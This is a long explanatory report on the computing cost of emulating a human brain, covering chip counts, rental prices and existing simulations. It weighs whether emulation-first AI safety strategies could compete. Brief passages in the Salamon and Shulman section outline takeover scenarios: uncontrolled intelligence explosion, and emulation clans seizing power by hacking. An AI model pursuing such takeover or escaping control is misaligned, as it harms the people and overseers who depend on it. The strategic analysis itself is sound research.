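# The computing cost of human brain emulation, and whether emulation-first AI safety strategies could compete

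## What do emulation-first strategies propose, and what is their compute penalty?

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular person's brain into software, in enough detail that the software thinks and behaves as that person would. Nobody has done this. Some people who worry about advanced AI favour emulation-first strategies, in which emulated humans would arrive before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society about as much as industrialisation did) or help manage its arrival. The appeal is that a copied person starts out with human motives, which nobody yet knows how to instil reliably in a machine-learning system, a program that gets its abilities by training on data. The most obvious drawback is that reproducing what brain cells do on computer chips takes far more computing than a machine-learning system needs for the same work. The ratio between the two is the compute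 penalty.

### What an emulation is

A human brain holds about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike runs along the neuron's output fibre and reaches other neurons at junctions called synapses, of which there are about 170 trillion. Each synapse passes the signal on with its own strength, and a neuron that receives enough excitation in a short time fires its own spike, all within milliseconds. A busy synapse also becomes briefly stronger or weaker within a second or so, and it can change more lastingly over minutes and hours. Over days and weeks, whole synapses form and disappear. A brain learns and remembers through these changes, which are called plasticity. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical 2026 essay posted under the name djbinder, compares a brain's wiring to the weights of an artificial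 neural network, the numbers that training adjusts. However, engineers normally freeze a network's weights when training ends, while a living brain keeps adjusting its synapses.

To build an emulation, researchers would chemically preserve a brain after death, cut it into very thin slices, image the slices finely enough to see single synapses, and trace which neurons connect to which. They would also need the rules by which neurons respond and change, which they can learn only from recordings and experiments on living tissue. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The most advanced model of an entire animal is of the worm *C. elegans*, and it can crawl but not learn. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) is more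 optimistic, and expects emulation of a small animal's brain function within several years and of a human brain perhaps within a lifetime.

The safety argument for emulation depends on how it differs from simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues take the distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the internal processes behind them, while an emulation matches the outputs because it carries out the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer would either recall the event or report that it could not.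 The diary holds far less information than the writer's brain, so many different minds could have produced the same pages.

The same applies to motives as to the childhood memory. A program that has learned to sound like a kind person has matched some outputs, but we can't predict how it will behave in a situation unlike anything in its training. An emulation should behave as the original would, for the original's reasons, but only if the copy is good enough. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, so a model can qualify as an emulation and still be a poor one. The compute required also depends on the "chosen level of detail". Modelling a neuron as a branching structure with many compartments takes about a hundred times more compute than modelling it as a single point.

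### The case Salamon and Shulman made

The best-known outline of the emulation-first argument is Anna Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, drawn from joint work with Carl Shulman. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) Salamon argues that a very capable intelligence rearranges the world to suit its goals. Designing a powerful AI with acceptable goals is difficult because the range of possible goals is huge and most of them would be fatal to people if pursued on a large scale. Copying a person avoids this design problem, and Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" because people have long experience of other people.

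Salamon proposed in a 2011 conference abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, using existing psychology to choose whom to copy and mechanism design to build institutions for the copies. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that devises rules under which self-interested people behave as the designer intends. Because emulations are software, an operator could also test a candidate, restart the same candidate from a saved file, and run a different version of the test. The operator could then confine each copy to a narrow role in which its conduct is predictable.

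Rules for managing emulated humans could be ready years before the first one runs. Safety measures for an unfamiliar kind of AI have to wait until somebody knows what the AI looks like, and by then its developers may be in a race and tempted to cut corners. Salamon added that a leading developer might gain more time by running its emulations fast, if hardware was plentiful.

Salamon acknowledged drawbacks in the talk. Many people would find it abhorrent to restart emulated people from disk until they behave, and Salamon conceded that moral objections might rule this out. A dictatorship could use the same technique to keep its servants' loyalties fixed. A clan of copies of one person might take over by economic means or by hacking. There was no experimental evidence that emulation would be safer, and there could not have been any. The 2011 abstract cites an informal 2009 poll in which most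 workshop participants thought emulation was the safer route, but a poll of enthusiasts is weak evidence. The case for emulation rests on inferring what copied humans would be like from what humans are like.

Salamon and Shulman also warned that emulation is "not a stable state", because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. A world with emulations would therefore move on to either another form of AI or a lasting halt in research, and eventually to one of a few stable states: totalitarianism, extinction, or an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself past human ability) that people either control or do not. The practical question was whether a period of emulation makes a good final outcome more likely. Salamon thought it probably did, and was least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first, since the brain imaging and computational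 neuroscience it requires would also speed up brain-like AI.

More recent critics have built on that last admission. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* grants that a true human emulation would be an aligned or mostly aligned AGI, meaning one whose goals fit with human interests. But it argues that research would produce partial emulations, such as accurate long-term models of single neurons, long before a whole one, and that AI developers would use them to build more capable machines. This objection would hold even if emulations needed no compute to run. Supporters respond by setting conditions for the strategy rather than rebutting the objection. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), held as many people were shortening their forecasts for AGI, described emulation as software that is human-aligned simply because it is based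 on human brains. It made the strategy depend on AGI not arriving very soon, and on a concerted effort that could speed up emulation considerably without creating new dangers.

The 2011 abstract argued that fast emulations would have much more researcher thinking per unit of computing power, which would favour deep theoretical understanding over brute-force methods in the AI they went on to design. Other computers seem slow to a mind running quickly, so it can do more thinking for each calculation they perform. But this assumes that emulations leave most of the world's hardware free for other uses. If a single emulated researcher occupies a large computing cluster, thought is scarce relative to calculation, and the same argument favours brute-force methods. In the talk, Salamon described hardware accumulating for years while the software lagged behind. A compute penalty would hardly matter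 with that surplus of hardware, but it would matter a great deal without it.

### Three jobs for an emulated person

Proposals differ in what the emulated people would do, and therefore in how much computing they require. A convenient unit is the person-hour of emulated thought. If ten copies run for eight hours at twice real time, each experiences 16 hours. Together they produce 160 person-hours, which require 160 times as much computing as one.

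The most common proposal is for a government or an AI developer to copy a few people whose judgement it trusts and have the copies work through the dangerous years, either on safety research or on supervising AI systems. Salamon argued that many fast copies could supervise later, less humanlike machines. The computing needed grows in step with the work and has no obvious ceiling, because more AI activity requires more supervision. The copies also have to learn on the job, since researchers need to remember and build on earlier results. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that an emulation without plasticity might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but not longer. This use therefore requires the most hours of emulation, and emulations that keep learning throughout.

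A more ambitious plan is to enhance one faithful emulation in steps until it surpasses any human, in the hope that its human motives survive the changes. The plan starts with a single emulation, but the search for improvements multiplies the compute needed. Salamon compared the brain to spaghetti code, badly suited to tidy upgrades, but thought people could still try variations and copy whichever worked. Each variation is another emulation, which must run long enough to show whether it has become cleverer and whether anything else has gone wrong. Testing a thousand variants for a hundred hours each would take 100,000 emulated hours, and an enhanced brain with more neurons would need more compute per hour than the original. The enhanced mind would then have to compete with the best machine-learning systems of the day. In an essay, djbinder therefore judges the plan unlikely to work unless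 the whole world stops improving those systems, and adds that the effects of altering a brain are probably harder to interpret than the effects of altering a machine whose architecture its builders control.

The least demanding strategy uses an emulation as a specimen, a working example of human values that researchers could study to learn what other AI systems should aim at. One emulation, run occasionally, might be enough. If people's values vary too much for one person to represent the rest, the project needs more emulations, and present scanning methods destroy a brain for each one. Nobody expects a specimen to do enough useful work to cover its cost, so a high cost per hour is tolerable. Long running times become necessary only if researchers want to know what a person would come to value after years of reflection, because they would then have to simulate those years.

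The same essay questions whether the specimen is needed. It argues that language models trained on human writing already contain a rich picture of human values, and that researchers can interview living people without killing them. The diary example partly answers this objection, since writings and interviews are also outputs and contain much less information than the brain that produced them. Nobody knows whether the missing information would matter for alignment, and the emulation's contents would hardly matter if it arrived after the important decisions about AI had been made.

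### The penalty, and why it is a tax

For any given piece of work,

compute penalty = (computing an emulation uses to do the work) ÷ (computing a machine-learning system uses to do the same work equally well).

The top of the fraction is the number of hours the emulated person spends on the job multiplied by the computing that each emulated hour takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an emulated analyst needs four hours to write a briefing, that each hour takes 50 units of computing, and that a machine-learning system writes an equally good briefing with 2 units. The penalty is 200 divided by 2, or 100. If next year's system needs only half a unit, the penalty rises to 400 even though the emulation has not changed. Cheaper chips lower the cost of running both, so they change the ratio only if they suit one kind of program better than the other. The ratio also varies from task to task,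 and it has no meaning for tasks in which no machine-learning system can replace a human, such as finding out what a particular person would decide.

How large a penalty is acceptable depends on the purpose of the emulation. At the Foresight Institute's workshop, Jacob Cannell proposed a strict standard, the "economic parity challenge", under which an emulation's total cost, including scanning, must be no higher than that of AGI. An investor who wants emulated workers would have to insist on a similar standard. Someone who wants safety might pay more, and AI safety researchers call the extra cost an "alignment tax".

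The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines the term as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. The cost need not be in money: LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts developers' time, extra computing and lost performance. The compute penalty fits the definition, since the additional computing is what a developer would pay in order to have a mind with human motives in place of a cheaper one without them. (If the copy's motives turned out to be no better than the machine's, the payment would buy nothing.)

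In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike separated performance taxes, where the safer system does worse, from the effort of developing it and the delay before its release. Leike suggested measuring a performance tax by the extra computing the safer system needs, at the time of use, to match its rival. If a model has to produce two answers and keep the better one every time, it uses twice the computing, which is a compute penalty of 2 and a tax of 100%. A penalty of 100 is a tax of 9,900%.

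Development taxes, by contrast, are one-time costs. Leike's rough guess was that OpenAI spent 5–20% of the development cost of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on turning it into the better-behaved InstructGPT. Most of that effort would have been about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, and every user benefited once it was done. Emulation also has one-time costs, for working out the rules by which neurons change and for scanning each chosen person. But to remain an emulation, it must keep simulating the brain's internal dynamics, which requires more computing for every hour of thought. A second copy avoids a second scan but still needs its own computing.

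A recurring compute penalty can still be bearable in total if the work is limited. In Leike's example, AI systems do the alignment research for a new model, which would take 1% of the model's development cost without any tax. A 1,000% tax raises that to only 11%. The penalty might be limited in a similar way if emulation is a passing stage, as Salamon and Shulman view it. It ends if emulated researchers work out how to build a safe successor and then hand over to it, but if they have to guard against AI indefinitely, it continues while the amount of AI they must guard against keeps growing.

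Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguished competing on cost, which covers both building and operating a system, from competing on performance and on date. An emulation that was cheap to run but arrived ten years after AGI would fail on date. The compute penalty concerns operating cost. According to the EA Forum entry, Paul Christiano divided the possible responses to an alignment tax into finding someone to pay it, through persuasion or coordination among rivals, and reducing it. The same responses apply to the compute penalty, so whether an emulation-first strategy could compete depends on who would pay the penalty, for how long, and what would lower it.

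## How much computing does one human emulation need?

The answer depends on how much biological detail an emulation has to reproduce, which nobody knows. Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and similar steps) a computer performs each second. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated in *Whole Brain Emulation* that running a human brain in real time would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ FLOP/s, or 10⁴³ if the model had to follow individual molecules. The largest supercomputers of 2026 reach roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

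### The roadmap's levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom sorted possible brain models into eleven levels, adapting a scheme that John Fiala proposed at their 2007 workshop in Oxford. Level 1 contains only high-level mental functions, and level 11 goes down to quantum physics. For most of the levels in between, they calculated the computing needed by multiplying the number of parts in the model by the operations per update of each part and the number of updates per second. For example, a level 3 model has 10¹³ connections between groups of neurons, and each connection takes one operation per update and is updated 100 times a second, so the model needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Memory is in petabytes (PB), each a million gigabytes.

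| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 0.05 PB |
| 4 | Individual spikes and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8 PB |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10²² | 10 PB |
| 6 | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | 1,000 PB |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10²⁶ | 10,000 PB |
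| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 100,000 PB |
| 9 | Also where those complexes sit in the cell | 10³⁰ | 1,000,000 PB |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹¹ PB |

In an informal poll, most workshop participants expected an emulation to need level 4, 5 or 6, which means 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9. Even the three favoured levels span a factor of ten million, and Sandberg and Bostrom offered every figure as an order of magnitude at best. (Their entries for level 4, 10¹⁵ connections with 10 operations each and 1,000 updates a second, actually multiply to 10¹⁹.)

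An emulation can stop at one of these levels only if a simpler rule can summarise how the finer processes beneath it affect the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. For example, physicists can predict how a laser's light grows and decays without following every atom. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, so predicting the large eddies means simulating the small ones too. If the brain also lacked it, whole brain emulation would be infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a cut-off might exist at the synapse, where a rule about signal strength could replace the detailed chemistry. They added that early emulations might need finer models than later ones, because the builders would not yet know what they could safely leave out.

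Between levels 4 and 5 in the table, the required FLOP/s rise ten-thousandfold, but memory rises by only a quarter. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that processing speed would be the more serious obstacle. More recent work suggests that memory is, and working through one case shows why.

### Two scenarios from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues replaced the series of levels with two concrete models. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each neuron is a single voltage that rises when signals arrive, leaks away between them, and triggers a spike when it crosses a threshold. Each synapse has a fixed strength and passes on a pulse of current that rises and fades along a set curve. Simulating one neuron takes between 4 and 40 operations per simulated millisecond, so 86 billion of them would need between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s before counting any synapses. The model needs little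 computing because it leaves out the neuron's branches and the ion channels that shape its spikes. Its neurons cannot fire in bursts, as some real neurons do.

The more detailed scenario divides each neuron into five connected compartments, so signals can interact in the neuron's branches before they reach the cell body. Each compartment has its own voltage, which follows the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the flow of charged atoms through channels in the cell membrane. The synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, which reproduces brief changes in a synapse's strength by treating it as having a limited stock of resources that runs down with use and recovers afterwards.

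Both scenarios omit long-term plasticity, so neither emulation could form a new memory. They also omit glial cells, which surround and support neurons, and neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues call the second scenario only "moderately complex" and warn that a realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments. Their estimates also exclude the computing needed to fit the model to data before running it, which they considered too variable to estimate. A simulated body and surroundings would add little. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of the totals below.

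The operation counts for the detailed scenario come from the survey's public datasets, in the *Data Repository* of Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2026). The simulation runs in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per second of brain time. Each step takes 345 operations per neuron and 8 per synapse.

Neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 × 10⁶ FLOP/s = 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Synapses: 170 trillion × 8.0 × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 1.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

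Total: about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Simulating one neuron takes as much computation as simulating 43 synapses, but there are about 2,000 synapses per neuron, so synapses account for 98% of the computation. The total is about 700 times lower than the roadmap's figure for level 5, mainly because Sandberg and Bostrom assumed about 10,000 compartments per neuron, while this scenario assumes five. The total is still far above Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for matching the brain's performance at tasks, which does not require reproducing its cells.

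### From operations to chips

The sceptical 2026 essay that questions the need for a specimen of human values also estimates in detail how many H100s this total would require. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip with 80 GB of fast memory. It performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on its tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying dense blocks of numbers, the bulk of the computation in machine learning. A brain simulation cannot use these cores because its connections are sparse and irregular. The H100's ordinary circuits reach 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. Dividing the total of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s by that speed gives about 209,000 chips.

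Zanichelli and colleagues judged that a system such as Colossus, the cluster of 100,000 H100s built by the AI company xAI, could handle the detailed scenario. They quoted the cluster's theoretical peak of more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but that figure depends on the tensor cores. The ordinary circuits of 100,000 H100s supply about 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, less than half of what the scenario needs. Using 16-bit numbers raises the supply to about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

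Even 209,000 chips would spend most of their time waiting for data. The calculation so far assumes a clock-driven simulation, which updates every synapse at every step whether or not a signal has reached it. Each synapse's record takes up 16 bytes, so the chips have to fetch

170 trillion × 16 bytes × 10,000 steps ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes per second.

An H100 can move about 3 × 10¹² bytes a second between its memory and its circuits, a rate called its memory bandwidth. At that rate the job would take nine million chips. The essay assumes that reusing data could reduce this number tenfold, without explaining how, and estimates that a clock-driven emulation would need 400,000 to one million chips. Newer chips will not necessarily remove the problem. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has tripled about every two years, while over the same period memory bandwidth has grown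 only 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold.

Most of this fetching is unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so a typical synapse receives only a few spikes in 10,000 steps. Between spikes, its variables decay along a known curve. An event-driven simulation can therefore skip the synapse until a spike arrives, then calculate how far each variable has decayed and apply the spike's effect. This update takes about 100 operations, compared with 8 for a clock step, but at one spike a second it happens once instead of 10,000 times. That reduces the computation per synapse from 80,000 FLOP/s to 100.

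The computing needed for the whole simulation falls by much less than 800-fold, because the neurons' equations must still be solved at every step. Synapses now take 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, while neurons still take 3.0 × 10¹⁷. The total is 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 44 times less than the original figure. Neurons now account for about 95% of the computing, up from 2%. Even if synapses needed no computing, the reduction could not exceed about 47-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven methods to save "several orders of magnitude" even in the detailed scenario, but for a human brain that does not fit their own figures for computing per cell.

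Real hardware would lose some of the gain. When a neuron fires, the records of its 2,000 or so target synapses are scattered across memory, and graphics processing units (GPUs) such as the H100 handle scattered data badly. One benchmark suggests this slows the synaptic work threefold. Spikes also have to travel between thousands of chips, and the essay found no published measurements at that scale. It therefore assumes a 10- to 50-fold saving, with 25-fold as the central case. The top of that range is slightly above the ceiling.

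Using 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones roughly doubles the speed of an H100's ordinary circuits. It also shrinks the record for each synapse from 16 bytes to 10, since the part that identifies the connection must stay at full length.

The original scenarios left out long-term plasticity, which must be added for the emulated person to learn. Some forms of plasticity need little computing. One well-known rule strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. A program needs to apply this rule only when spikes occur, which takes roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The slow growth and loss of synapses needs updating at most once a second. Models in which calcium levels drive the changes need more computing because calcium varies continuously. The essay's central assumption is that plasticity doubles both the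 computing and the memory, with each synapse taking up 32 bytes before any reduction in precision.

Memory therefore decides the size of the machine. An event-driven program does not have to read idle synapses, but it still has to keep them somewhere. At 32 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses fill about 5.4 PB, which 16-bit numbers reduce to about 3.5 PB. Dividing by the memory on each chip gives

3.5 PB ÷ 80 GB ≈ 44,000 H100s.

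Using chips with more memory would reduce the number needed. The only other way to reduce it much is to store fewer synapses. Many synapses are very weak, so the essay proposes deleting the weakest 50–90%, a step called pruning. Moderate pruning leaves about 2 PB to store, and aggressive pruning about 1 PB. The essay's final estimates are 40,000 H100s without pruning, 20,000 with moderate pruning (the central estimate), and 10,000 with aggressive pruning.

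### How reliable is the range?

The essay credits its appendices, which contain this calculation, to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and describes the estimates as rough. Most of the arithmetic is sound, but the essay counts the benefit of 16-bit numbers twice when calculating how many chips the operations require, by halving the operations and also doubling the chip's speed. The correct figure is about 10,000 chips, not 5,000. The error doesn't change the main result, because holding the synapses takes more than 10,000 chips anyway. The essay also rounds down at every point in the range, since its memory figures give 44,000, 25,000 and 12,500 chips.

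Pruning is a much bigger weakness. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation still behaves correctly after losing half its synapses, as the essay acknowledges, yet the central estimate assumes that it does. Pruning is especially risky in an emulation that has to learn, because it may remove weak synapses that experience would later have strengthened. The estimate that keeps every synapse is better supported, but it may be too low. A 16-bit number has only about three significant digits, so a tiny change to a much larger value can be lost to rounding, and learning consists largely of tiny changes. Keeping the plasticity variables at 32 bits raises the total to about 4.5 PB, or 56,000 chips.

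The number of synapses is also uncertain, and the memory requirement is proportional to it. Zanichelli and colleagues use 170 trillion but say that reliable counts for the whole brain are hard to obtain. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, put the number at about 1,000 trillion (10¹⁵), as Sandberg and Bostrom did. The same calculation gives about 260,000 chips for that count and 26,000 for 100 trillion synapses, another common figure.

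Memory bandwidth could replace memory capacity as the limit. At one spike a second, event-driven updates move about 11 PB of data every second. By the essay's estimate, chips would achieve only 10–30% of their peak bandwidth because the accesses are scattered, so the updates would require 12,000 to 36,000 chips. At three spikes a second, the essay's more cautious figure, they would require 36,000 to 109,000. Simulating calcium could also strain bandwidth. An H100 can read through its entire memory fewer than 40 times a second, so a rule that required reading every synapse's full record 100 times a second could not run in real time on chips filled to capacity. Programmers would have to store the calcium values separately or find a way to update them only when spikes arrive.

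More detailed neurons would also change the estimate. Event-driven updating doesn't reduce the computation needed for the neurons' own equations, which grows with the number of compartments. With 100 compartments instead of five, the neurons alone would need about 46,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. With several hundred, processing speed would again become the main constraint. Simpler synapses would instead lower the hardware requirement, because they have less to store.

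An estimate of 45,000 to 55,000 H100s is easier to defend than 20,000 for this scenario, which includes long-term plasticity and keeps every synapse. A high synapse count or a high firing rate could make the number several times larger. The essay's lower figures are best read as targets that engineers might reach if pruning turns out to be harmless.

### What researchers have actually run

Several groups have simulated networks with about as many neurons as a human brain. These simulations show how computers handle the workload, but they are not emulations, because none of them copies the wiring of a real brain.

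| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Computing time per second of brain time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005, random network | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | 27 processors | 50 days |
| 2021, cerebellum only | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes of the K computer | 578 seconds |
| 2024, whole brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65–119 seconds |
| 2026, whole brain | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | Not reported |

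The 2005 simulation, by Eugene Izhikevich, fit on 27 processors because it didn't store its connections. The program generated each neuron's synapses from a random-number formula whenever it needed them, and got the same ones every time. Sandberg and Bostrom called this model "rather ill suited for brain emulation". An emulation must reproduce the wiring of a particular person, which a random-number formula can't generate.

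The fastest human-scale simulation with a published speed is described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (preprint 2022, journal version 2024). Lu, Du and colleagues used scans of one author's brain to set the number of neurons in each small region and the probability that each pair of regions was connected. They then sampled individual connections at random from those probabilities. The network used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and could not learn.

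Simulating one second of brain time took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, 79 seconds at 15 and 119 seconds at 30. The simulation therefore ran at about 1/65 of real time at the lowest firing rate, which is closer to that of a real cortex. The often-cited figure of 1/120 applies only to the highest rate.

These timings are also a rough test of how much computing time event-driven methods can save. The number of spikes more than quadrupled between the slowest and fastest firing rates, but the computing time less than doubled. If some of the time is fixed and the rest grows with the number of spikes, the fixed part accounts for about three-quarters of the 65 seconds. Reducing the number of spikes, or the time needed to handle each one, could therefore have sped up the simulation only modestly. The essay's calculation also includes a large amount of computing that doesn't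 depend on how active the synapses are.

Lu and colleagues report that each GPU's 16 GB of memory largely determined how many neurons they could place on it. Together the GPUs had about 224 terabytes, as much as 2,800 H100s. That allows fewer than 5 bytes per synapse, compared with the roughly 20 that the essay's plastic synapse needs after compression. Lu and colleagues also say that limited bandwidth, to memory and between chips, kept their neurons to an average of at most about 1,000 synapses each, while real neurons may have as many as 10,000.

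Wang and Aimone point out that the simulation had about a tenth of the brain's synapses, by their count, and used about a tenth of the computing power of an exascale machine (10¹⁸ FLOP/s). They infer that the largest existing computers are roughly powerful enough to model every synapse. This is true if the model can run slower than real time. Running the same simplified network in real time would take 65 times as many GPUs, or about 900,000, assuming perfect scaling. H100s are faster than the chips Lu and colleagues used, and better software would help, but the essay's 20,000 H100s would have to support more than three times as many synapses as the simulation had, with more detailed neurons and learning. Wang and Aimone also expect that adding learning and branching neurons could eventually make neurons account for most of the computing, as they do in the event-driven calculation.

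The network did reproduce some features of the scanned brain. At rest, its simulated blood-oxygen signals matched the real ones with an average correlation of 0.93. This is weak evidence of fidelity, because each point in the scan averages over roughly 800,000 neurons in the cortex, and Lu and colleagues had tuned the model to fit those same signals. They tuned a much smaller network, with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, and the signals hardly changed when they scaled it up, so the match can't show whether the wiring is right. The simulation also advanced in steps of 1 millisecond, which introduced numerical errors. After one second, its voltages differed by about 5% from those calculated with much finer steps. The error grows over longer periods, and an emulated researcher would need to run for months.

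In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues published *CerebroSim*, which describes a simulation with about twice as many synapses as the 2024 one, also built from brain scans. They ran 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They too used integrate-and-fire neurons and random synapses of fixed strength. They left out plasticity because they think biologists do not yet know enough to set its parameters across the whole brain. The main part of the computation took about 2,900 seconds, but they do not report how much brain time this covered, so the paper does not show whether it ran faster than the 2024 simulation.

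It does confirm that arithmetic speed matters little in this kind of work. The program sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of the hardware's theoretical peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸. The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2.7 PB of memory. That much memory is the same order of magnitude as the essay's estimate, even though the model's synapses are simpler and cannot learn.

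Feng and colleagues saved memory in two ways, but only the first would help an emulation. They compressed the index each processor uses to look up which of its synapses belong to which distant neuron. In a test on part of the brain, this cut memory use to 65% of the original, and it would work just as well with real wiring. They then regenerated synapses from a formula instead of storing them, which cut memory use to 22% of the original. As with Izhikevich's model, this works only because the synapses are random and never change.

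Their results are more encouraging about communication between chips, the part of the essay's calculation with the least evidence. The average message carrying spikes was only 357 bytes, far too small to use a fast network efficiently. But spikes in the model, like real ones, take time to reach their targets, about 76 time steps on average. The program used that delay to bundle messages and send them while other calculations continued. As the network and the machine grew together from 144 nodes to 18,432, the main computation lost only 9% of its efficiency. Real-time operation would leave far less time to send messages in the background.

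None of these human-scale simulations includes the detailed neurons that the essay's estimate is based on. The closest comparison that Feng and colleagues cite is a 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex by Kuriyama and colleagues, with 9 million biophysically modelled neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 8 × 10⁸ FLOP/s for each neuron and its synapses. The corresponding figure in the detailed human scenario is 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP/s before any event-driven savings, for a brain with almost 10,000 times as many neurons.

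## How much more does an emulation cost than a person or an AI model?

The sceptical 2026 essay that estimated 20,000 H100-equivalents per emulation compares an emulation with a human professional, with the AI models that could run on the same chips, and with the price of having an AI model write a memo. The ratios range from 40 to about a million, and most of them are larger at late-2026 prices.

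### The price of an hour

The essay assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour, so one emulation costs

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 per hour of operation.

Its range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips gives $20,000 to $80,000.

Rents have risen since. According to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, most one-year contracts cost between $1.50 and $2.05 per chip-hour at the start of 2026, so $2 seems to have been a fair price then. By April they cost $2.10 to $2.70. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 on 28 November. At that price, an hour of emulation costs about $59,000 and a year of continuous running about $517 million. If the emulation needs 50,000 chips, which is the better-supported figure for one that keeps all its synapses, an hour costs about $148,000.

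The rental rate is uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per chip-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At those rates, the emulation would cost $55,000 or $71,000 an hour. A customer who wanted 20,000 chips for a year would expect a discount, but would also need them in one tightly linked cluster, which prices for single chips don't reflect. Rents may fall again, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips. The uncertainty about rents matters less than the uncertainty about how many chips an emulation needs.

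Newer hardware doesn't lower the cost much at current rental prices. An emulation needs chips mainly for their memory, and Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, compared with the H100's 80 GB. About 5,600 B300s would hold as much as 20,000 H100s, but renting them at $10.85 an hour each would cost about $60,000 an hour.

The cost of an hour of work also depends on how fast the emulation runs and whether it sleeps. The essay estimates that the same chips could run an emulation at up to five times real time, because they are needed to store synapses and have arithmetic capacity to spare. At that speed, the cost of a person-hour would fall to $8,000 at the old rent and $12,000 at the new one. That speed is probably too optimistic. If chips achieve at most 30% of their peak memory bandwidth on scattered data, as the essay also assumes, 20,000 of them could run the emulation at about three times real time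 at best. Sleep would raise the cost. Employers don't pay for the hours their staff spend asleep, but an emulation that needs sleep to consolidate its memories would have to keep running during those hours. If it slept eight hours for every 16 awake, each waking hour would cost half as much again.

### Against a professional

The essay assumes a senior professional costs $200 an hour. An emulation running in real time costs 200 times as much, and one running at five times real time costs 40 times as much. At the November rent, an emulation costs roughly 60 to 300 times as much as the professional, or about 740 times as much with 50,000 chips running in real time.

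This is the easiest comparison to interpret, because both options provide an hour of a capable human's attention. It suits a government or company deciding whether to emulate people or hire them. For emulation to break even, the emulated person's time would have to be worth $59,000 an hour, or $118 million for a 2,000-hour working year.

The essay also predicts that human emulation will arrive only after AGI, and argues that an AGI cheap enough to transform the economy can't cost much more than human wages. An emulation's premium over a human would then be a minimum for its compute penalty relative to AI. That inference fails if emulation comes first or if AI still does the work badly, but it requires no other assumption about what future AI will cost.

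### Against AI models on the same chips

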